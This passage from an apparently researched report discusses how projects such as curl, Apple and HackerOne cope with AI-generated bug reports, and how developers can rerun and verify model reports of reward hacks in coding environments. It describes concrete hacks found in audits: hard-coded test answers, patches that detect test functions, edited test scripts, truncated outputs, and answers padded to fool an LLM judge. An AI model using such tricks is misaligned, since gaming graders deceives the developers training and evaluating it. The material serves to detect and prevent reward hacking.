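curl tried to deal with the reporters themselves. In a May 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to declare any use of AI and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent AI slop. Three or four reporters owned up, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule had some effect, but not enough. Stenberg also considered charging a fee for each report, which would have changed the researcher's arithmetic directly. The project decided against it because handling international payments and refunds would be a burden and because a fee would put off some people with real findings.

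HackerOne makes more use of reporters' records. Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates an industry-wide surge of over 100% in report volume to February 2026, when more advanced AI tools appeared. HackerOne responded by assigning reports to analysts based on the skills needed, the severity and the researcher's history, so that an experienced researcher's report doesn't wait behind reports from a new account running automated tools. Stenberg had found that reputation scores and HackerOne's other settings weren't enough to protect curl.

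A researcher's reputation may also affect decisions that ought to depend only on the flaw. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%, and the two had equal scores in the rest. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Success raises a researcher's score, so better results may explain some of the difference in reputation. Two similar reports can also describe flaws that do different amounts of harm. In one pair, both researchers showed that an attacker could load the vendor's page inside another site and trick visitors into clicking on it. One vendor fixed the flaw. The other, Kubernetes, replied that a click on its page couldn't change anything sensitive, which seems a good reason to treat the reports differently.

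Rate limits apply regardless of a report's content. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day wait for anyone who reaches the cap, although researchers can ask for a higher one. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes how the cap affected Bynario, a team of seven researchers that had reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026, Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks and hit the cap when it tried to report five of them. One of the five turned limited access through a Mac's screen-sharing feature into root privileges and was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple later contacted Bynario, but the cap had already delayed the kind of report the program is meant to attract. A cap most restricts the researchers who find the most exploits, and spammers can presumably get around it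 by opening more accounts.

curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency arose. They don't yet know whether attackers took advantage of the break.

The effect of removing payment is hard to judge. curl's report volume doubled after the bounty ended, so the change didn't stop people from reporting. Report quality improved, but better AI tools appeared around the same time, and other open-source projects noticed the same trends. An audience member at Stenberg's February talk said their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Ruby, Node and Rails kept paying in 2025, and their volumes stayed roughly flat while curl's slop reports increased. Payment may attract some bad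 reports, but it doesn't seem to explain most of what happened. Other vendors have restricted who can take part. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) covers GitHub's split into a public and a private program, and Lee confirms that the surge has been smaller in private programs.

Elastic uses automated review to reject about 70% of reports before anyone tries to reproduce them. Automated review can take over much of the reading, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a flaw. The maintainer behind Adventures in Nodeland reviews reports with an AI agent, and finds that this more often means explaining to another AI why some behaviour is outside the software's threat model (the attacks its developers intend it to resist) than fixing a bug.

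### Filtering reward hack reports

curl had a much easier time with proposed changes to its code than with vulnerability reports. In January 2026, Stenberg explained that no human needed to look at a proposed change until it had passed about 200 automated jobs, and that AI-generated changes had therefore not been a problem. By October they had become one. Many contributors were submitting changes they didn't seem to understand, and curl limited each person to two open proposals. The automated checks still kept out code that didn't work, but they couldn't tell whether a working change was any good.

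A developer can screen reward hack reports in a similar way by requiring a runnable exploit. For the sample report about the Roman numeral task, a program would submit the four-entry table and, if the reward were 0, reject the report before anyone had to read it. Suppose a model reported that the grader gives full reward to a function that always returns an empty string. That function fails all four tests, so the program would reject the report, however convincing its explanation or invented output. A check like this would also have rejected the HTTP/3 report.

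The check can't reject a report whose exploit is actually a correct solution, because a correct Roman numeral converter also earns full reward. Similarly, a bug bounty reporter may demonstrate a real bug but wrongly believe it is a vulnerability.

How much time the check saves therefore depends on what is wrong with the invalid reports. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 reports are valid. If 80% of the invalid ones contain exploits that earn no reward, the program leaves 240 reports for people to read, which takes 3.6 hours per valid report. If only 20% do, it leaves 810, which takes just over 12 hours per valid report. A bounty that attracted reports like those curl received in 2025 would be close to the first case, and one that attracted reports like those of autumn 2026 might be closer to the second. Unlike the text filters, the program should lose hardly any valid reports, as long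 as the exploit earns its reward reliably.

If the developer applied the same rule to every report, it would lose reports about other kinds of broken task. A model that has found an over-strict grader would submit a correct solution that earns 0, so those reports need the opposite check. A model that thinks a task is impossible has no exploit to run, so somebody will have to read its explanation. Apart from these exceptions, the developer has little reason to ration reports as Apple did, at least at this stage, because running another short function through the grader takes almost no compute.

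## Rerunning the exploit and confirming the reward

Submitting the four-entry table to its grader takes about a second, but rerunning an ordinary security exploit can take days, mostly because somebody has to rebuild the software it attacks. The abstract of a November talk at a conference of the software security organisation OWASP (2026) lists what reports tend to leave out, including the exact old version of the software, a plugin that must be switched on, and the data the application needs before the exploit will run. As a result, teams argue about most reports instead of testing them.

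### Why real flaws fail to reproduce

*Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these omissions matter. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software, reported over 17 years. A memory error lets an attacker tamper with a program's memory, often crashing it. The analysts followed a fixed procedure so that the results would depend on the reports and not on their own hacking skill. If a report didn't name an operating system, they used a Linux release from about the same year. If it had no installation instructions, they used the standard commands. They counted a report as a failure if it lacked a software version or a proof of concept, and as a success if the program crashed.

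| Information the analysts used | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| One website at a time, for five popular sites | 4.5% to 43.8% of the flaws each site covered |
| The five sites together | 43.9% |
| Everything cited for flaws in the CVE catalogue | 62.5% (182 of 291) |
| Reports of flaws outside the catalogue | 26% (20 of 77) |
| Total for all 368 flaws | 54.9% |
| The same 368 flaws after further debugging | 95.9% |

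The first round took about 1,600 hours. The analysts then spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, or about 12 hours each, and reproduced 151 of them. If a triage team had closed all 166 as impossible to reproduce, it would have been wrong about at least 151.

The most common omissions did little harm. About 95% of the flaws had no installation details in any source, but the standard commands usually worked. Individual websites often left out the software version, but other sources nearly always supplied it. A missing proof of concept, or missing instructions for using one, did much more harm. The first round of reproduction failed for all 43 flaws without a proof of concept and for 83 of the 97 without instructions for running one. The analysts also had to correct errors in 33 of the proofs of concept that did exist.

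Some of the missing details were hard to guess. One report named a vulnerable version of coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, but the flaw existed only in copies that included a particular patch from the Linux vendor SUSE. A flaw in the programming language PHP appeared only if the analyst had compiled PHP with a graphics library enabled. In another case, running the supplied file did nothing. The analyst had to use it to generate a C program, compile that program into assembly code, and give the assembly code to the vulnerable program.

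AI agents can now do much of this work cheaply. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system that reproduced 428 of 841 recent vulnerabilities. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), the better of two models reproduced 56 of 100 Linux kernel flaws in a single run, at an average cost of $4 per flaw, including failures. But agents do much worse when the target is hard to rebuild. *ReproBench* (2026) tested five models on 30 vulnerabilities, some of them in router software, and gave each model three tries at each. The models got nearly full marks for triggering the flaw on the real target in only 11 of the 150 pairings of model and vulnerability.

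The developer of a training environment should find reproduction easier than Mu's analysts did, because it already has the software. The analysts spent most of their time setting up environments and compiling programs, whereas a developer may start thousands of copies of its environment every day. The developer still needs the reporter to supply the exploit and explain how to run it.

### Automatic checks

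Reproducing an exploit requires rebuilding the software and determining whether the exploit worked. A well-designed check can automate the second step.

*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The test starts three virtual machines. The first runs a server with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. The second sends the server a private message containing a long number. The third, the attacker's, sends a malformed request and saves whatever comes back. If the saved data contains the number, the attack worked. Nobody has to understand the exploit to interpret this result. The developer can also repeat the test with a patched version of OpenSSL, and the number should no longer appear.

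Nguyen and colleagues supply a fixed set of checks, such as whether a user has gained root privileges or a file contains a certain string. This makes it harder for an agent to write both an exploit that prints "success" and a test that looks for that word.

Google uses a similar check in its bounty for Linux kernel exploits. The researcher must steal a flag from a machine that Google controls, and software later reruns the exploit to measure how often it works. A flag is good evidence only if exploiting the reported flaw is the only practical way to get it. The flags in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not meet this condition.

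A reporter's own claim of success is a poor substitute for rerunning the exploit. Brumley (2026), chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, warns in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that models readily claim to have hacked something without demonstrating it. He wants models to submit an input that makes the program misbehave, because naming a suspicious function could be a lucky guess or a hallucination. Claims were more reliable in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, whose agents finished work on 76 vulnerabilities and claimed success on 58. A second model reran the tests and agreed with all 58 claims. The claims were probably so accurate because the agents had been developing and running executable tests as they worked.

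The check also has to match the claim. Brumley's team tested models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 of the flaws but used only 30 to run code of its choice. Google's Gemini triggered about half and could not use any of them to run code of its choice. A check that accepted any crash would have overstated what both models could do.

A crash may also come from a flaw other than the one reported. Brumley, whose team won a US government hacking contest, reports that half of the programs the organisers prepared by hand contained vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. One way to check is to run the same input on a copy with only the reported flaw fixed. If the copy still crashes, the reported cause may be wrong.

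For a reward hack, this check is simply the reward, which the developer should read from the grader and not from the report.

### The rerun procedure

A developer could check the sample Roman numeral report as follows.

1. Pin the environment version. Record exact identifiers for the task, grader, software libraries and any model that acts as judge.
2. Start from a clean copy. Files left by the reporter's attempt could help the exploit succeed or prevent it from working.
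3. Run only the submitted exploit. The developer shouldn't add missing steps or use other files from the reporter's attempt. If a step is missing, it can ask the reporter and start again.
4. Grade the result in a separate environment that the exploit can't alter.
5. Record the reward, along with the grader's log and any errors.
6. Run a baseline, which means repeating the process without the exploit.

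Reflection AI, which trains open-weight models, learned the value of the fourth step from its own tasks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), many of them originally ran the grader in the same environment as the agent. This left them open to reward hacks, so the company moved the grader out of that environment.

But a separate environment can make a true report look false. Suppose the grader runs on the model's machine during training, and a model reports that it can get full reward by replacing the test file. If the developer reruns the exploit with the grader on another machine, the original test file is still there and the exploit earns 0. The developer should therefore first rerun the exploit in a disposable copy of the training setup and record the reward that the training software would receive, then grade the same work on another machine. If the reward is high the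 first time and 0 the second, the exploit probably depends on tampering with the grader's surroundings.

The simplest baseline is to submit nothing. Reflection AI required every terminal task (one done through typed commands) to give a reward of 0 to a script that did nothing and 1 to a reference solution, in five attempts each. The Roman numeral report also includes a failing submission, so the developer can compare four results:

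| Submission | Reward if the report is right | Likely explanation if the reward differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | The grader accepts anything, or the reward comes from somewhere else |
| Four-entry table with 1994 | 1 | The exploit doesn't work on this version |
| Four-entry table with 1995 instead | 0 | The report has the wrong cause |
| Correct converter | 1 | The grader is over-strict, or the rerun is broken |

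The last row checks the rerun itself. If a correct converter earns 0, the developer can learn very little from a 0 for the four-entry table.

### How many runs are enough?

The Roman numeral grader always tries the same four numbers, so repeated runs should give the same result. Other hacks depend on chance. A grader may choose its tests at random, an exploit may depend on the timing of two programs, or an LLM judge may accept the same unfinished essay only some of the time. Even carefully pinned environments can give inconsistent results. Nguyen and colleagues found a few tests that passed during evaluation and on local machines but failed in an automated build system.

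Suppose a hack works one time in five. The chance that it fails in all of *n* independent runs is 0.8ⁿ. A single rerun would miss it 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. For the same chance, a hack that works half the time needs five runs, and one that works one time in 20 needs 59.

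The same arithmetic applies to Reflection AI's baseline check. If a grader wrongly rewarded an empty submission one time in five, it would still have a 33% chance of giving five zeros in a row.

Bounty programs can require exploits to work reliably. In one version of the rules for its kernel bounty, Google paid an extra $10,000 if an exploit worked in at least 90% of runs, and for one especially well-protected target it required exploits to work at least 70% of the time. For exploits of V8, it required an 80% success rate and an average running time under five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*. A developer shouldn't apply these limits to reward hacks. If a model attempts a task 64 times, a hack that works one time in five will earn high reward about 13 times, and training will reinforce it.

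One successful run doesn't confirm a hack if the submission could also have passed without it. Suppose the baseline pass rate is 5% and the reporter claims that the exploit raises it to 60%. The developer runs the exploit ten times and accepts the claim if enough runs pass. In the table, a null claim is one whose exploit has no effect, so each run still has a 5% chance of passing.

| Passes required in 10 runs | Null claims accepted | True claims accepted |
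|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 83.4% |

Four passes seems a reasonable requirement. If 950 of 1,000 reports made null claims and 50 made true ones, the developer would accept about one null claim and 47 true ones. If only two passes were required, the developer would accept about 82 null claims but only three more true ones. The attempt that prompted the report shouldn't count towards the total, since the model may have filed the report only because that attempt happened to pass.

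Even an error rate of 0.1% could matter in a large training run. Reflection AI generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If 1% of them had led to null reports, this test would have accepted about 1,000. The developer could put every accepted report through a second set of ten runs, which would leave about one null report, but only 89% of true reports would pass both rounds.

Less reliable hacks need more runs. If the true pass rate is 20% rather than 60%, only 12% of true claims would get at least four passes in ten runs. If the developer does 50 runs and requires at least seven passes, they would accept about 90% of these true claims and about 1% of null claims. Fifty runs still take little compute for a short function and a fast grader, but not for an agent that works for hours on each attempt.

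### Giving the instructions to a weaker model

One of the 2026 bounty proposals prompted a suggestion for testing reports that consist of written instructions. The developer would give the instructions to a weaker model and measure whether its reward rises sharply on a random subset of tasks. The weaker model would also have to agree that the instructions describe a valid exploit.

A large rise in the pass rate would be good evidence that the instructions work for someone other than the reporter and on more than one task, regardless of how convincing the explanation sounded. The figures above fit this test well, since the weaker model passed 5% of the time without the instructions and 60% with them.

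The random choice of tasks is important. Suppose the weaker model passes half the time on one task in ten and never passes on the others, so its average is 5%. If the developer picked one task and ran it ten times, it would accept about 8% of null claims under the four-pass rule, because it would pick the easy task one time in ten. Choosing ten tasks separately would bring this back to 0.1%. Some exploits work only on certain tasks, and the proposal lets the reporter describe which ones. The developer then has to measure the baseline on those tasks too, because the reporter could otherwise describe tasks that the weaker model already does well.

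The baseline also needs many runs. If the weaker model's true pass rate were 20%, it would have an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, which could lead the developer to assume a much lower rate. At a true rate of 20%, the four-pass rule would accept 12% of null claims. The developer can reuse the baseline runs for many reports.

The main weakness is that good advice raises reward too. Imagine that a report on the Roman numeral task told the weaker model to find the largest of 1000, 900, 500, 400 and so on that fits into the number, subtract it, write the matching symbol, and repeat. The weaker model might go from 5% to 60% because it had learned how to write a converter. Instructions to hard-code the right answers for 4, 9, 40 and 1994 could produce the same rise. The rewards alone wouldn't show which report described a hack.

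The weaker model's opinion is supposed to help here, but the reporter may learn to make ordinary advice sound like an exploit.

The proposal offers a better test for exploits that work on any task. The reporter could demonstrate them on a task where it is impossible to earn reward legitimately. Good advice would be useless there, so any reward would have to come from cheating. This test would work for an exploit that overwrites the file containing the reward, but not for the four-entry table, which works only because of the particular numbers one grader checks.

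### Reruns that test the wrong thing

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes two failures in its own checking software. Neither produced an error message.

The audit confirmed a set of exploits and then tried to write tests that would block them. Its software looked up each exploit by its position in a results file, but a later run on 100 tasks had regenerated that file. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploits used in the repair runs differed from the ones the audit had confirmed. The software kept going because it still found an exploit in every position.

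The second failure was in a script for rechecking exploits. When only part of an exploit's patch fitted the program's code, the script applied that part, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. The standard command could not apply the patch for any of the 25 confirmed exploits. The benchmark's own software had applied them all with a more tolerant method.

A similar mistake could ruin the Roman numeral check. If the script dropped the line for 1994 from the four-entry table, the function would fail one test and earn 0. The developer would then reject a true report after testing code the reporter never submitted.

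The audit's software now stops with an error if it can't apply the whole patch. That would not have caught the regenerated file, but a checksum would have, because it is a short code calculated from a file's contents and changes if they do. When a researcher exploits an unpatched kernel flaw, Google asks for the flag and a checksum of the exploit first, and for the exploit itself later. This is mainly to keep the details private until there is a patch, but it also lets Google confirm that the file hasn't changed. A developer could record a checksum when each report arrives and compare it before every rerun.

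A rerun should treat a missing result as an error, not as a reward of 0. In each of the audit's attack runs, between 7 and 21 patches produced no result. Even a completed rerun can be misleading. The audit rebuilt 147 successful attempts at terminal tasks by replaying the agents' actions, and five failed the second time. If a replay fails, the developer should therefore try again and look at where the two attempts diverged before rejecting the report.

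## Showing that the task was not done

A successful rerun confirms only that the submission earns a high reward, and a correct solution would also earn one. The table shows the possible combinations of reward and task success.

| | The submission does the task | The submission doesn't do the task |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | Correct grading, so a report of a hack is a false alarm. Example: a correct converter | Hackable task, so the report is valid. Example: the table of 4, 9, 40 and 1994 |
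| Low reward | Over-strict grader. Example: a converter that returns "IV" when the grader expects "IIII" | Correct grading. Example: the same table with 1995 in place of 1994 |

The developer can read the row off from the reward, but has to find the column some other way.

### Over-strict graders

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in Python projects. A model writes a patch from the bug report without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

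In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task involved changing the diagrams that the tool pylint draws, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from the mathematics library sympy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

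The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI examined tasks that a model had failed, and over-strict tests make models fail, so the rate of flawed tasks among the other 362 is probably lower.

A benchmark's tests can reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Many had tests that were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common label was low coverage, meaning that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

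The two flaws can occur in the same task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems. In nine of them, the grader accepted only one of several valid answers or contained a wrong test. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers in four of these nine problems, but in only one of the other 145. On some of the nine, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing, so hard-coding was practically the only way to earn the reward. If a model reported such a hack and the developer blocked it without fixing the tests, the task would become almost impossible to pass.

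A report that a grader is too strict needs evidence that the submission does the task, which is usually harder to get than evidence that it doesn't. One wrong output is enough to show that a converter is wrong, but proving it correct means checking all 3,999 numbers. The check is sometimes quicker, as in the pylint case, where the developer only has to look at the import error and see that the task never mentions the function's name.

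### From a passing patch to a confirmed hack

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* looked for reward hacks in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a four-step process that continued after a patch passed the tests.

1. Attack. Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the problem.
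2. Run the tests. The audit ran every patch in which the attacker's stated confidence was at least 7 out of 10.
3. Compare the text. Software removed spaces and comments from the changed lines, treated `return None` and `return` as the same, and compared the result with the gold patch. A match means that the attacker submitted the true fix.
4. Probe. Claude Opus 5.5 read the bug report, the gold patch and the unlabelled candidates, then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marked the inputs that the bug report mentions. The audit ran the script twice on the gold patch, dropped any input that gave varying results, and ran the rest on each candidate.

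The probes follow a method that Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) developed for ordinary model patches in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. In one of their examples, sympy raised an error when asked to create a point with real coordinates while a certain setting was off, wrongly reporting that the coordinates were imaginary. A model's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, and the tests passed. A probe then tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference version correctly rejected it, but the model's version accepted it.

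The audit's results narrowed like this:

| Stage | Patches | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 127 | 49 |
| Passed the tests | 25 | 14 |
| Text differed from the gold patch | 20 | 11 |
| Behaved differently on at least one probe | 18 | 11 |
| Behaved differently on an input from the bug report | 5 | 4 |

Three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the true fix. If the audit had relied on the tests alone, it would have reported 28.6% of the tasks as hackable, instead of the checked figure of 22.4% (11 of 49).

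Some of the remaining patches were blatant. One checked which functions were running and changed the program's behaviour only inside two of the test functions. Another returned the fixed string that the test expected, whatever the input.

Counting only differences on inputs from the bug report gives 8.2% (4 of 49), but neither this rate nor the 22.4% is quite right. The 22.4% includes some differences that hardly matter. One patch handled everything in the bug report correctly and differed only on an odd way of writing a type annotation. The 8.2% leaves out at least one obvious hack, a patch that should have worked for every property of a class but worked only for one called "bar", the name in the test. It was left out because the probe that exposed it used an input that Opus had not marked as part of the bug report. A person who read the patches counted eight tasks, which is between the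 two.

The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 28, 29 and 28 of the tasks hackable in three runs, an average of 57.8%. So a developer who finds no hack in an environment has learned only that a particular attacker did not find one at that time. The audit also gave its attackers part of the answer, an excerpt from the gold patch, which a model in training normally does not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%.

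When the excerpt was hidden, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests (31%) had the same text as the true fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see what to avoid. In its notes, the attacker labelled one of its "exploits" as the minimal true fix. When a bug needs only a line or two, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The attacker may also have memorized some fixes. OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to recite the gold patch from a short hint for one of the three tasks that had accepted only the true fix.

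The 31% is more relevant to a bounty, because the reporter won't have the reference solution. A developer that paid for every passing exploit could expect to pay for many correct solutions. The rate among real reports may be lower, since a model could decline to report when unsure, whereas the audit told its attacker to produce something.

A surprisingly high pass rate is only a weak sign that a task can be hacked. The audit tested this with 134 public sets of results. Models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, but most of that gap appeared because the hackable tasks were possible to pass at all. Compared with other passable tasks, the hackable ones stood out only slightly, and only when the audit combined all three attacker runs.

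### The same steps for the Roman numeral report

The developer has already done the first two steps, because the reporter supplied the attack and the rerun gave a reward of 1. Suppose the reference solution uses the method from the earlier example of good advice, which repeatedly subtracts 1000, 900, 500, 400 and so on. The comparison and the probes then give the following results for the four-entry table and two other submissions that also get full reward from the grader.

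| Submission | Same text as the reference? | `roman(5)` | `roman(400)` | `roman(0)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | "V" | "CD" | "" |
| Four-entry table | No | "" | "" | "" |
| Table of all 3,999 answers | No | "V" | "CD" | error |
| Subtraction, but without the 400 step | No | "V" | "CCCC" | "" |

The textual comparison can show that a copy of the reference is correct, but it can't show that any other converter is wrong, because there are many ways to write a correct one. The probes are used to judge the rest. The four-entry table fails at 5, the input named in the report. The full table behaves differently from the reference only at 0, which doesn't count because the task covers 1 to 3999.

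The last submission looks like an honest mistake. Its author forgot one step, and the four tests pass without it. It's still a wrong solution that gets full reward, so it shows just as well as the four-entry table does that the task is hackable.

But it's harder to catch, because the converter is wrong only for numbers with a 4 in the hundreds place, which is 400 of the 3,999. Six random probes would miss the error 53% of the time, and twelve would miss it 28% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires 29. A model that reads the code should choose better inputs than random ones, but the easiest solution is to require the reporter to name an input that the converter gets wrong. The developer then only has to run that input and check that the task covers it.

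In this small task, the developer could also test all 3,999 numbers in well under a second. A patch to a large program has far too many possible inputs for that, so even if all the probes agree, the submission might still fail on an input they missed.

### Rewarded patches in real training data

To see what graders have actually rewarded, rather than what they would accept from an attacker, the audit applied the same check to data from SWE-smith, which makes coding tasks by putting bugs into working programs. SWE-smith released 5,016 attempts used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The project kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

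The audit excluded patches whose text matched the reference fix, then tested one remaining patch per task in 12 repositories. Of the 873 patches that gave a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) differed on a case described in the task. In R2E-Gym, a second public training set, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case described in the task.

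Not all of these differences are failures. The first model to review the 169 patches classified only 60 of them as wrong. In 15 of the cases it classified as harmless, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. When a probe shows that two programs give different answers, somebody still has to check the task to find out which answer is right.

Some of the wrong patches resemble the four-entry table. One recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table the model had written. The audit also attacked a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and found a database query rewriter that was really a table of the 16 tested queries, and a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

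### Adding more tests

The simplest alternative to writing probes is to hold out some tests. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, to a maximum of ten, and let the agents read the rest. A solution that memorises the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs but not in general. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues count those four as false alarms because they wanted to know how often agents cheat. A developer checking a report can use those same four as evidence that the visible tests let inadequate solutions through.

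Hidden tests from the same suite have the same gaps as the visible ones. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test because the whole suite lacked the inputs that would have exposed them. In the Roman numeral task, hiding the test for 1994 would catch a solution that only looks up the other three numbers, but the converter without the 400 step would still pass. Hidden tests can also be too strict and reject a correct solution.

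A project may already have tests that the benchmark doesn't run. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues also ran all the other tests in each project, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. Running existing tests requires no new test writing, so it seems a sensible first step.

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to read each solution and judge whether it was a hack. On problems with sound graders, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and caught all 12 known hacks. That is a small sample, though, and the programs were short. In a study of larger codebases, described below, similar judges caught only 42–65% of the cheating.

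In one EvilGenie submission, Google's Gemini edited the testing script, but its solution was correct even under the original script. Because the task was done, the submission doesn't prove that the grader can be fooled. *SimHack* (2026) treats a similar case differently. Models could submit their own test function along with a solution. If that function was weaker than the real tests, the attempt counted as a hack even when the solution worked, because it showed an intention to hack.

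If a model reports that it can edit the testing script, the developer can ask it to do so again with a plainly wrong solution, such as a converter that always returns "X". If that solution earns full reward, nobody needs to argue about whether the task was done.

The most ambitious approach is to write new tests for each submission. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent split a task description into separate requirements and look for ones that a passing submission might violate. The agent wrote a test for each suspected violation and kept it only if the reference solution passed and the submission failed. A second agent then compared the test with the task description, without using the reference solution, and discarded it if it demanded something the task didn't ask for.

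In one case, a program had to save compressed snapshots, and the official test checked that one snapshot was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's submission cut the end off the compressed data whenever it was too long. The test passed, but the truncated data was no longer a valid compressed file. A test that tries to open the snapshot exposes this.

Yao and colleagues refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions across five benchmarks, or 34.4%. The rate was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.6%. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch partly to avoid weak tests.

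*Auditing Reward Hackability* checked a later version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 passing ones, or 0.9%. The gap probably isn't mainly due to the two studies using different submissions. In the audit, 542 of the 1,344 submissions (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's result. Models then reviewed whether the differences mattered, which eliminated almost all of the 542. The two studies seem to have found similar rates of difference from the reference but counted different shares of those differences as failures.

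If the reference in TestJack lacks something the task requires, it fails the new test, and the agent discards a valid test. Task descriptions can also leave requirements unstated. When a task only implies a requirement and most models skip it, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the description and don't count it. They concede that models may skip a clear requirement because no test rewards meeting it. If several models had learned the same shortcut, this rule could leave it uncounted. The rule would not exclude the four-entry table, because the task states the range 1 to 3999.

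A test that correctly refutes one submission may wrongly refute another. When Yao and colleagues reused tests across all the submissions for a task, a full audit confirmed only 49% of the refutations. A developer who has confirmed one report should therefore be careful about using that report's test to decide the next.

### Corrupting a correct answer

A developer can test a grader without an attacker by taking the reference solution's output, introducing a known error and submitting the result. If the grader still gives full reward, it accepts a wrong answer. The developer can be certain the answer is wrong because they introduced the error themselves.

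The audit did this with 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program that used no language model made 780 spoiled outputs by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output. Another four graders accepted outputs that were off by more than their stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table in which every location was "not a number".

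None of the one-shot attacks had found any of these five flaws. An AI agent with up to an hour per task had also failed to hack the four affected tasks it finished. Spoiled outputs reveal values that a grader never reads and tolerances that are too wide, which attackers can miss because they look for shortcuts.

For the Roman numeral task, the developer could wrap the reference converter so that it gives a wrong answer for one number, and repeat this for each number in turn. The grader would reject four of the 3,999 faulty converters and accept the other 3,995. This would show the grader's flaw before any model reported it.

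The developer can also make changes that should not affect the grade. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its grader with altered versions of the reference actions, some still valid and some not. A grader that rejects a valid version is too strict.

Some cases need expert judgment. One of the five graders accepted a map of a physical quantity with every value multiplied by 1.34. Whether that is wrong depends on how far the method may reasonably underestimate, and the audit left the question to specialists. Spoiled outputs also resemble correct ones, so they won't reveal stranger attacks that adding noise or scaling values can't produce. For example, during training with Gaia2's grader, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which caused the LLM judge to pass them by mistake.

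### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

If no honest solution can pass a task, then any submission that passes it must rely on cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks, and told models to follow the task description when it conflicted with the tests. One kind of change replaces the expected answer in a single test, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

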